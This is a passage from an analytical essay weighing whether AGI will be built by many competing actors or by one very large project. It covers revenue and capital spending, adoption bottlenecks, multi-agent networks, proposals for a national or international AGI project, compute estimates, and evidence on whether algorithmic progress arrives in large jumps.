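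Competition may also hold prices down. The revenue forecast behind *AI 2027* projected that OpenAI would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027, partly by selling AI workers for $2,000 to $20,000 a month. Those prices look hard to sustain if a rival is less than a year behind. With less revenue, OpenAI could buy less compute for research, so its models would improve more slowly and automate less work.

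Revenue figures for 2026 support only part of this argument. OpenAI's revenue was running above $40 billion a year by August, according to The Business Times (2026) in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Reuters (2026), citing one source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. OpenAI would need to grow two and a half times in less than a year to meet the forecast, which no longer seems far-fetched. The need to find customers has therefore slowed these companies less than the argument suggests. But at least two companies have revenue on this scale, so neither has the market to itself.

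AI developers have become more dependent on outside capital. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. That is nearly seven times the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is loose because the four companies also build for their own products and for other customers, but it shows how much of the equipment others are paying for.

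Whether serving customers takes compute away from research also depends on the period considered. Suppose a company spends $20 billion on computing to serve customers who pay it $40 billion (again with invented figures). This month, the chips serving those customers can't do research, which slows research if chips are scarce. But over the year, the business leaves $20 billion for research and other costs that the company would otherwise have to raise from investors, which speeds up research if money is scarce.

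Investors and suppliers can delay a data centre, refuse more money or press for a product without necessarily helping to design the AI. They can do this to a single very large project as easily as to one company among many. Dependence on other firms makes it less likely that a company can finish AGI in isolation, but we can't infer from it how many companies will be trying.

### Slow adoption and many bottlenecks

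A new method has to become a product before it changes much, and organisations then have to learn to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that both steps are slow and that AI will transform the economy over decades. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open possibility even for AGI. Its effects might be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and they might arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

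Electricity and information technology both followed this pattern. Tomašev and colleagues cite research on a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising, so their measured productivity falls before it rises. An accounting firm that wants to hand work to AI agents may first have to put its records in order, decide who is responsible for errors and retrain its staff. Until then, a better model may not help much.

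Ege Erdil, a researcher who worked at Epoch AI before co-founding the automation company Mechanize, expects most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, not from automating research. If he is right, speeding up one activity will leave many others as bottlenecks. For example, if AI does 90% of the work in a process instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the process becomes at most ten times faster. If AI does only half, it becomes at most twice as fast. The remaining tasks differ from one industry to another, so automating them would take the knowledge of many firms.

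Whether slow adoption delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI is a system that could do the work, it exists before anyone adopts it, and a hospital that takes ten years to buy it does not directly delay it. OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform people at most paid work, so a system may not qualify until it has the tools and records it needs to do that work. Slow adoption can also delay AGI under the first definition, but only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for training and the experience that developers gain from real use. A company with very patient investors could do without some of both.

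So the argument from adoption supports a forecast of economic change better than a forecast of who builds AGI. Erdil's bottlenecks are more relevant to the route to AGI, at least if each one requires a different skill that a general model lacks. Byrnes thinks a true AGI would learn each skill on the job, as people do. If current methods can't produce a system that learns this way, developers may have to deal with the bottlenecks industry by industry.

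### How much the best system counts for

A single system could be the most capable in the world and still do a small share of the world's AI work. This possibility came up in the comments on Asya Bergal's post *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020). Bergal worried that a great many people would be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. She thought this was particularly likely if progress depended more on software than on compute and if organisations couldn't keep their software secret. At the time, large organisations made most of the frontier progress in machine learning, but smaller teams followed closely and often reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources.

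One reader objected that before many people can build AGI, a few people can, and one of them probably will. The answer was that being able to build it is not the same as deciding to. If each capable actor has a 1% chance of going ahead, it takes on average about 100 such actors before somebody does. With exactly 100 actors who decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

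At 10% each, the average falls to ten. The 1% figure was based on the assumption that laws or shared fear of the risks would hold most people back. Another reader doubted this because he had talked to only two people who considered building AGI an important goal, and both seemed determined to do it. Two people are a poor sample, but the most determined actors are the ones who matter here.

The spending example came from a different commenter on Bergal's post, who assumed gradual progress and imagined three levels of AI at work at the same time:

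| Level | Number of systems | Cost to deploy each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best system | 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Slightly worse | 100 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Worse again | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10 billion |

The best system accounts for $10 billion of the $30 billion total. The commenter concluded that the first AGI wouldn't have much influence, because the other systems together would be more powerful.

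That conclusion assumes that a dollar is equally productive at every level. If a dollar spent on the best system does twice as much as one spent on the others, the best system's share rises to 20 ÷ 40, or half. If it does ten times as much, the share is 100 ÷ 120, or about 83%. Some problems may also require the best system, however many cheaper ones work on them. The figures are illustrative, and the commenter offered no evidence that spending will divide this evenly.

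The commenter also noted that the example fails if the best system is very expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on research and can then run each copy for $10,000. For another $10 billion it can run a million copies of the best system, and few customers would pay the same price for a worse one. Today's models are closer to this case than to the table, because training takes a huge effort and a single copy needs only a small part of a data centre. Much then depends on whether the company keeps the copies for its own research or sells access and lets customers adapt them to jobs such as financial trading.

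Falling costs make a long commercial process with many actors more likely over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of running the same AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs $10 billion to deploy would cost $100 million after about 3.3 years (log₄ 100) and $10,000 after about ten (log₄ 1,000,000). The three levels can persist only if someone keeps building a new and more expensive system at the top. This has happened so far, but as a result, a growing share of AI work may come from formerly leading systems and their copies.

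Copies of the same AGI may not count as separate actors, even if customers everywhere run them. One commenter expected the copies to coordinate so well that they would act as one agent, even without being told about each other. The reply was that businesses won't pay for an AI unless they have reason to think it will serve them, so suppliers will adapt each copy to its customer. Copies can also compete, as they already do when developers train a program by making it play against itself. It isn't clear which view is right for AIs much more capable than today's. In either case, one company could build the system that millions of customers use.

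### General ability without a general system

On the fourth route, nobody has to build a single system that qualifies as AGI. In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson suggested that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass a Turing test by imitating a person in conversation. Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", a growing stock of AI services, is a fuller version of this idea. No service would need goals beyond its own job. For example, one service might propose designs for a bridge, a second test their strength and a third estimate their cost, and people would then choose a design.

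Tomašev and colleagues describe how such a network could form without a plan. Companies build agents for different purposes by surrounding a model with instructions, tools and checks. A setup that helps an agent review contracts may hinder it in analysing proteins, so agents become more specialised even if they run on similar models. If no agent has the right skill for a job, the agents can break it into smaller parts and divide these among themselves.

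The agents need a way to find each other and exchange work, and common standards are starting to provide one. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024, and Google Cloud followed with Agent2Agent in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards could matter as much for general ability as improvements to the agents themselves. They also think adoption could be very rapid if connecting agents is cheap.

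The network might work like a company, in which agents share an aim and one of them hands out tasks. It might also work like a market with no central coordinator, in which agents buy skills from each other and prices show where those skills are in demand. In both cases, AI agents may have advantages over people because they can exchange large amounts of information quickly. One coordinator could also, in principle, talk to every member directly, whereas large human organisations need layers of managers partly because nobody can listen to ten thousand colleagues.

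Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that groups of AIs should make better discoveries than one very capable model. They draw on research about human science, where a diverse group tries more approaches, keeps unpopular ones alive for longer, and lets some members take risks while others check the evidence. In one of their examples, most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid for decades, partly because a well-known 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, and it proved correct.

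Diversity among models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each overlook a certain flaw 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. If a shared gap in their training hides the flaw from all three in 10% of cases, they will all overlook it slightly more than 10% of the time, and adding similar models can't bring that below 10%. For this reason Singer and Garzino Demo don't think it is enough to ask one model to criticise its own work. They also reject "mixture of experts" models, which send different parts of the input to different internal components, because developers train those components together and they tend to share blind spots.

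Elsewhere they are less strict, and say that instructing copies of one model to reason like an economist and a political theorist can bring the benefits of diverse perspectives without a second model. That may produce more varied ideas, but it wouldn't remove the shared gaps they warn about. They don't directly compare a diverse team with the best single model using the same amount of computing, and a company would want that comparison before paying for a team.

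A single frontier company could also build a team of different models by training several on different data and having them debate. Models from separate companies would probably differ more, but the large companies all train on much of the same public text and use similar designs. The case for diverse AI therefore supports having many systems, and it supports having many actors only to the extent that one company can't produce enough variety itself.

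### Whether one model would absorb the specialists

The main objection to the combination route is that a good enough general model could do the specialists' work. Genewein and colleagues offer some support for this, though they mostly discuss groups of AGIs becoming superintelligent, not weaker agents becoming AGI. They write that specialisation in today's groups is "often superficial". Developers usually take one general model and give each copy different instructions. Such groups often gain from having many copies work at once, not from each copy becoming good at something different. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this will change.

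People specialise because learning takes years and each person has limited time. Einstein, for example, couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. A surgeon who spent ten years learning law would have to give up a good deal of surgery. But a company can train a model in both subjects, pay for the training once, and then make as many copies as it likes. The reasons for dividing work among people may therefore apply poorly to AI, except where one skill interferes with another or a smaller model is much cheaper.

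Price is the better argument for specialists, but falling computing costs could undermine it. Suppose a general model does a task for $1.00 and a specialist does it for $0.20, plus $0.30 to find the specialist and check its work. The specialist is cheaper, at $0.50 in total. If computing then becomes four times cheaper and the cost of finding and checking stays the same, the general model costs $0.25 and the specialist $0.35. The specialist is no longer worth using, even though it still costs only a fifth as much to run. It keeps its advantage only if better standards reduce the cost of finding and checking about as fast as the cost of computing falls.

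Single models have also improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues argued for the patchwork idea partly from the limits of individual systems, most of which had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, at a success rate of 50%. A model that excels at software can still fail at easy tasks in other areas, but a network adds less when its best member can do more of the job alone.

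Specialist agents would be harder to replace if they held something a general model can't learn. A hospital's agent may be the only one with permission to read its patients' records, and a factory's agent may control the only machines that can test a new part. But if the owners gave a general model the same access, it could do the work without a separate specialist. The hospital and the factory would still be needed for their data and equipment, but the company that trained the model would have built the AGI.

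## The case for one very large project

Some people expect the last stage of building AGI to be an engineering job so big that only a very large company or a government could pay for it. They accept that the theory will come from many researchers over many years. But they think that once the theory is good enough, a project with enough money can finish the work, and the best-funded project has the best chance.

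### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, explain when money can do this. They define AGI more strictly than usual, as AI that at least matches humans in every cognitive domain. A research problem has a large "surface area" if many people can work on separate parts of it at once. If each step depends on the one before, the surface area is small and extra staff spend most of their time waiting.

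A rough formula (not theirs) shows how much this matters. If a problem contains S years of work that must happen in order and P person-years that people can share out, then N people need

T = S + P ÷ N years.

Suppose a project needs P = 1,000 person-years of work that can be divided among its staff, plus S years of work that more staff can't speed up. If S is 20, raising the staff from 100 to 10,000 shortens the project from 30 years to 20.1. If S is only 2, the same increase shortens it from 12 years to 2.1. A field is on the runway when S has become short enough that massive funding could bring success within a few years.

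Levin and Maas take their main example from nuclear weapons. They think the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still not have had a bomb by 1935. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, and nobody knew about nuclear fission until the end of 1938, so officials wouldn't have known what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists could list the main remaining problems, such as separating isotopes, working the metals and shaping the explosives around the core. The Manhattan Project assigned these problems to different teams. It also built several kinds of uranium plant at once because nobody could be sure which would work best. The project produced a bomb in about three and a half years.

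Extra funding for AI buys chips more reliably than it produces new ideas. Levin and Maas point out that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of theoretical advances. They therefore think the "runway", the period when a very large project could greatly speed up the arrival of AGI, is closer if progress depends mainly on computing. They suggest six signs that it is approaching, including a clear list of sub-problems.

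### Approaching the runway, already on it, or no runway at all

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that AGI most likely still required some basic discoveries. In that case, the people who make those discoveries may not be the ones who build AGI. Once the remaining work looks like engineering, a government that had ignored AGI could decide to rush to build it. It would also realise that its rivals could do the same, which would give it a reason to start before it was sure. This could produce two or three enormous projects in different countries, each trying to build AGI alone.

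They also considered whether the field was already on the runway, because larger versions of existing models would be enough. In that case, a government could have overtaken OpenAI simply by outspending it. Levin and Maas doubted this, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. Five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development, and they would surely have paid for AGI if someone had shown them a convincing plan. The same reasoning now suggests that the field is on the runway, since AI companies raise and spend far more than they did then. But investors can be wrong, and Genewein and colleagues describe a consensus that current methods fall short of AGI, which is evidence against this view.

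If there is no runway, one last discovery turns existing technology into AGI almost at once and at little cost. No government can speed this up much, because nobody has a plan to fund until the discovery is made. A small project might make the discovery, although a frontier company would be better placed if it works only on very large models. Levin and Maas would find this outcome surprising. They note that the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. These examples are weak evidence because they are all megaprojects, which need large-scale engineering almost by definition. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman needed no megaproject to publish the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and it now protects most internet traffic.

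### Sprints that began too early

Governments have misjudged before how long it would take to build intelligent computers. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would draw many logical inferences in parallel. The engineers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved quickly and few customers wanted the specialised ones. The project ended without producing the intelligent, conversational computers its planners had described.

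The American defence research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. It funded work on a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and software for planning battles. Levin and Maas put its cost at about $100 million a year for ten years, and they think DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway to what people now call AGI.

Neither programme was a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. In 1983, when GDP was about $3.6 trillion, that share would have been more than $14 billion, and DARPA spent less than a hundredth of that. But more money would probably not have helped. A Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of 1985, could do about 2 billion operations a second, and at that speed GPT-4's training would have taken more than 300 million years. Levin and Maas describe the runway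 mostly in terms of theory, but it also seems to depend on the price of computing, which a single government can do little to change in a few years.

They argue that the danger deserves attention even if nine sprints out of ten are premature. That is reasonable for planning, but forecasters could then learn little about the date of AGI from news of a state project. If only one sprint in ten succeeds, an observer who knows only that a government has started one should give it a 10% chance of success.

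### What a Manhattan Project would cost now

According to Levin and Maas, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. They thought only a few of the richest states could spend on AGI at the scale of Manhattan or Apollo, and that doing so was effectively beyond the private sector.

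Five years later, Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, updated the figures in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* They also use 0.4% of US GDP for the Manhattan Project, which by then came to $122 billion a year. They put Apollo higher, at about 0.8% or $244 billion, counting all US spending on NASA.

The roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 is nine times the 2020 yardstick and about six times the newer one, so Levin and Maas were wrong about what private companies could afford. But much of this money pays for things other than AGI, including cloud servers that other businesses rent, computers that run search, advertising, video and existing AI products, and Amazon's warehouses. The total doesn't show how much is left for research and training new models. The four companies together would have to spend about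 17% of it on that work to reach the newer yardstick of $122 billion.

A single project would need a much larger share of one company's capital spending. The four companies average $181 billion each, so one of them would have to put about two-thirds of its capital spending into AGI to match the Manhattan Project. The private sector as a whole may therefore have passed the Manhattan Project's level of spending without any single project reaching it.

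### Calls for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the state would take over AGI development. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expected officials in Washington to start asking whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project" around 2026 or 2027. He thought that by then they would see AI as a decisive military technology and China would have begun a formidable effort of its own.

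The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the commission's top recommendation.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts much of Aschenbrenner's argument, including that a vast increase in spending will produce AGI and that armies will need it. It disputes his conclusion that the state must therefore take over the research and the data centres. Electricity, aerospace and the internet also mattered to armies, and private companies still run large parts of all three. One reader replied that nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because training AGI on an enormous cluster of chips would, like enriching uranium, be a difficult step that a government can watch. That is a good reason to expect some government control, but a state can guard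 five companies' clusters without merging them.

Berg and Ho estimated what a national project could do if it did merge them. They assumed that the government would spend at Apollo's level for three years and then use all the chips for a single training run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the bracket sums three years in which each dollar buys 30% more computing than the year before. An H100 chip provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles the result. A separate estimate from Nvidia's expected sales gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is roughly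 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend.

Their electricity estimate may be too low. They calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and they think the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 could cover it. They seem to have multiplied the power by the same 40% they use for speed. But a chip working at 40% of its maximum speed can still draw most of its full power, and without that reduction the requirement would be about 18.5 gigawatts.

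Berg and Ho also note that developers have to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these take time whatever the budget. They add that a war over Taiwan could give the government a reason to start a project and also cut off its supply of chips. The estimate is about compute, so we can't use it to judge whether the resulting model would be AGI.

### A CERN for AGI

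Some people would prefer an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that member states fund together. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for something like this in 2017, mainly because he thought university laboratories were too small and companies too focused on their own products. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposing that one international institution develop the most advanced AI and that member states ban such work everywhere else.

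CERN is a useful model for sharing control of an AGI project, but not for estimating its cost. Levin and Maas report that the Large Hadron Collider costs a little over $1 billion a year in full operation, less than a hundredth of the current Manhattan yardstick. CERN also has no commercial competitors, because there is no market for discoveries like the Higgs boson. An AGI consortium would have to outspend AI companies or persuade governments to stop them, and stopping them would require the United States and China to agree.

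### What Washington has centralised so far

By December 2026 the American government had pooled some scientific data and computing and begun to coordinate its AI policy, but it had not taken over the training of frontier models.

The Genesis Mission sounds most like a national project, but its stated purpose is to apply AI to science, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. In the order that created it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy runs a shared platform that combines federal datasets, the national laboratories' supercomputers, AI models for particular sciences and robotic experiments. Companies take part by agreement and keep control of their own models and data centres.

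The work is also divided among many projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 in the first year. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits.

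FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that, after a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission and industry about $2.5 billion. Even if all of this were for a single year, it would be about 6% of $122 billion. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft included about $468 million for Genesis. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said funding was limiting its impact.

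The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is a committee of officials that coordinates federal AI policy. Its name doesn't refer to a project to build superintelligence, because "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and its members come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), so its report is due in early February 2027 and could propose something more centralised.

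So far the administration has left development to the companies. On 3 December its officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to set dates for outside audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Justice Department has a task force to protect AI from criminals and foreign states. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that when the task force was announced in November, the attorney general said "American innovators" would continue to power development. The military is a large customer of several competing projects, with agreements to use eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and national security.

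### Whether pooling would speed up the work

The best argument for pooling is that it would give one project far more compute without making more chips. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American AI computing under one organisation would give it four or five times as much compute as the largest project has now. If training compute otherwise grows fourfold a year, that increase equals 12 to 14 months of growth. One project could also avoid the duplication that occurs when competing companies train similar models and keep their failed experiments secret from one another.

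Pooling chips through a merger is a one-time gain. Afterwards, the project would have to buy new chips at the usual pace, and a year of reorganisation would use up most of the benefit. Many of the pooled chips also serve customers, who would lose that service if the project used all the chips for training.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect a central project to be more bureaucratic and think that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. One organisation can pursue several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did. But its leaders had to choose those methods, and the leaders of an AGI project might reject an unpopular idea that a competing company would have tried.

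Other countries would also respond. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or even blockade Taiwan. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and pooling brings its AGI forward by 12 months. If China reacts by bringing its own forward by 15 months, the American lead shrinks to 9 months. DARPA's response to the Fifth Generation project is a mild example. Rivals' reactions also make security hard to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would attract more serious attacks.

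A very large project could also arise without a government, if training became so expensive that only one company could afford it. Davidson and Hadshar think rising costs will reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to develop and brings in $250 billion. Two companies splitting the revenue equally would each receive $125 billion and make a profit, but three would each receive about $83 billion and lose money. This example probably overstates how many companies could survive, because competition would lower prices and reduce the total revenue. They add that antitrust law discourages monopolies, and that a government can get what it needs through contracts. They take more seriously the chance that one company will pull far ahead by using AI to automate its research, but think regulators could prevent this, for example by making the leader sell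 access to its models cheaply.

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. It would have no Western competitor able to expose wrongdoing, less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and very close ties to the government, all of which would make a coup easier. The best reply starts from their estimate that a catastrophe from AI escaping human control has less than a 10% chance of happening. Someone who thinks this much more likely could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a project that could slow down. They acknowledge that this trade-off could overturn their conclusion, though they doubt that a single project would slow down if its purpose was to beat China.

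## Whether the remaining progress comes in large or small steps

Progress is "lumpy" when a few large advances account for most of it. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching AGI takes a thousandfold improvement in methods. If one idea supplies all of it, whoever finds that idea can reach AGI without any earlier lead, so a small project has a real chance. If it takes a hundred steps of about 7% each (1.0715¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1,000), a project that finds one of them is only 7% better than its rivals and still needs the other ninety-nine. To get them, it has to hire the people who find them, buy the results or read about them, which favours large companies and groups of firms that share their results.

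### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpiness

Hanson thinks innovation in most fields isn't very lumpy. In a 2018 blog post, he cited research finding that most of innovation's value comes from many small improvements, and he suggested citations as a rough measure of an advance's size. The distribution of papers' citations, relative to the average for their field and year, has nearly the same shape in most fields. Hanson said he would reconsider if citations in recent machine learning were unusually lumpy.

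The citation distribution that fields share is still very uneven. On the usual fit, a lognormal curve with a variance of about 1.3, the most-cited tenth of papers gets about 44% of a field's citations. Hanson's evidence is therefore compatible with large advances in every field, and mainly counts against the view that AI will have far more of them than other fields. Citations also measure attention, so they miss methods that companies keep secret.

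Yudkowsky answered with cases in which a small change had an enormous result. One was the evolution of humans from apes with similar brains. Another was the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes k more on average, one split leads to kⁿ splits after n generations. After 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size if k = 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k = 1.001. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor by stacking graphite and uranium in layers. Each layer raised k a little, and the one that took it past 1 was much like the others.

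Small steps can produce a sudden change if there is a threshold, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI had one. But a threshold doesn't necessarily favour a small project. Fermi's team needed more than 300 tonnes of graphite to reach a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and a group with a tenth of that would have failed.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure well above its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement:

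size in years = (new value − value the trend predicts) ÷ progress per year.

If the record for the longest bridge has been rising by 10 metres a year and should be 1,000 metres by now, a new bridge of 1,300 metres is 30 years ahead of the trend. If the record has been rising by 1% a year instead, the same bridge is about 26 years ahead (ln 1.3 ÷ ln 1.01). The researchers had to use their judgement to choose the curve, and the choice matters more for bigger jumps. They also left out the first example of anything, such as the first scooter of a new brand, because going from zero to one is an infinite jump by this formula.

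At that stage AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years of progress, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. In 2020 it published a fuller study of 38 trends, which found ten events that had caused clear jumps of more than a hundred years, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable. About 32% of the trends had at least one jump of this size, and 53% had a jump of some kind. But the researchers chose many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump, so these shares are at best an upper limit for ordinary technologies. Even in this sample, jumps of more than a hundred years occurred only about once per thousand years of data for each trend.

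Measuring jumps in years of usual progress makes them look small in a field that moves quickly. If AI methods improve threefold a year, a ten-year jump is a 59,000-fold improvement (3¹⁰). A hundredfold improvement overnight would be only a 4.2-year jump, yet it could easily determine which project finishes first. The low base rate is better evidence against an enormous jump at AGI than against one big enough to change the winner.

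### Arguments for a jump at AGI

AI Impacts considered eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none strong enough to raise its estimate above the base rate, though it regards the question as open. One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, as Byrnes believes. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so AGI would have to be unusual even among simple inventions. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't address Byrnes's specific evidence from the brain.

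Another argument for a large step is that the owner of the first AGI could quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies, much as Christiano does, that many copies of a slightly worse system would usually be running already, as with any other software. Copying can't create a jump by itself, though it makes an existing one bigger.

The argument from uneven skills seems stronger. A machine can't replace a person until its weakest necessary skill is good enough, and by then its other skills may be far better than a person's. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough to sell might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people can use the good skills earlier, as drivers already do with computer navigation, but concedes that some skills can't be separated this way. A human driver can't steer with a computer's speed, for instance. If present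 models lack only one or two abilities, such as learning on the job, a modest advance could suddenly make all their other abilities more useful.

AI Impacts also considers the possibility that smooth technical progress crosses a threshold in value, as when a boat becomes good enough to reach the next island. If a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second were worth a hundred times more than one that fires just under, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to make it, and the buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in power per dollar. This argument works only if manufacturers can see the threshold coming. A small project that cheaply reached an unexpected threshold would keep most of the gain.

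AI Impacts noted that feedback loops are common and rarely run very far, but said that a quantitative model pointing to very fast growth would make the argument from self-improvement strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) have since built a quantitative model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each one-point rise on a general capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it is rising. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter, but a forecaster can no longer dismiss self-improvement just because feedback loops rarely run very far.

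### How fast AI methods improve

AI Impacts would also have expected more jumps in AI if the field's history had included a substantial one. In 2013, Katja Grace looked at older fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that she described the improvements as mostly incremental and fairly smooth over several years. She also thought her sample was optimistic, partly because people notice problems where progress is fast.

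Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year. Ho is now less confident in this figure. His method assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and he accepts that correcting this could change the result greatly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he finds that the error bars on published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He guesses that the true figure, including the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold.

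MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the cost of matching an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. A later developer can often match a model by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an old one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute. At 16-fold a year, copying the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $6 million a year later, so a small project could follow a frontier company cheaply. This rate does not apply to getting ahead of that company, because there is no better model to copy.

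Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of three well-known figures, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one.

### How much came from a few changes

A smooth yearly rate can hide a few large advances. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by replacing one component at a time in a small modern language model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7.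 Small improvements partly overlap, so a project that combines many of them gains less than their individual results suggest.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. For each design they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

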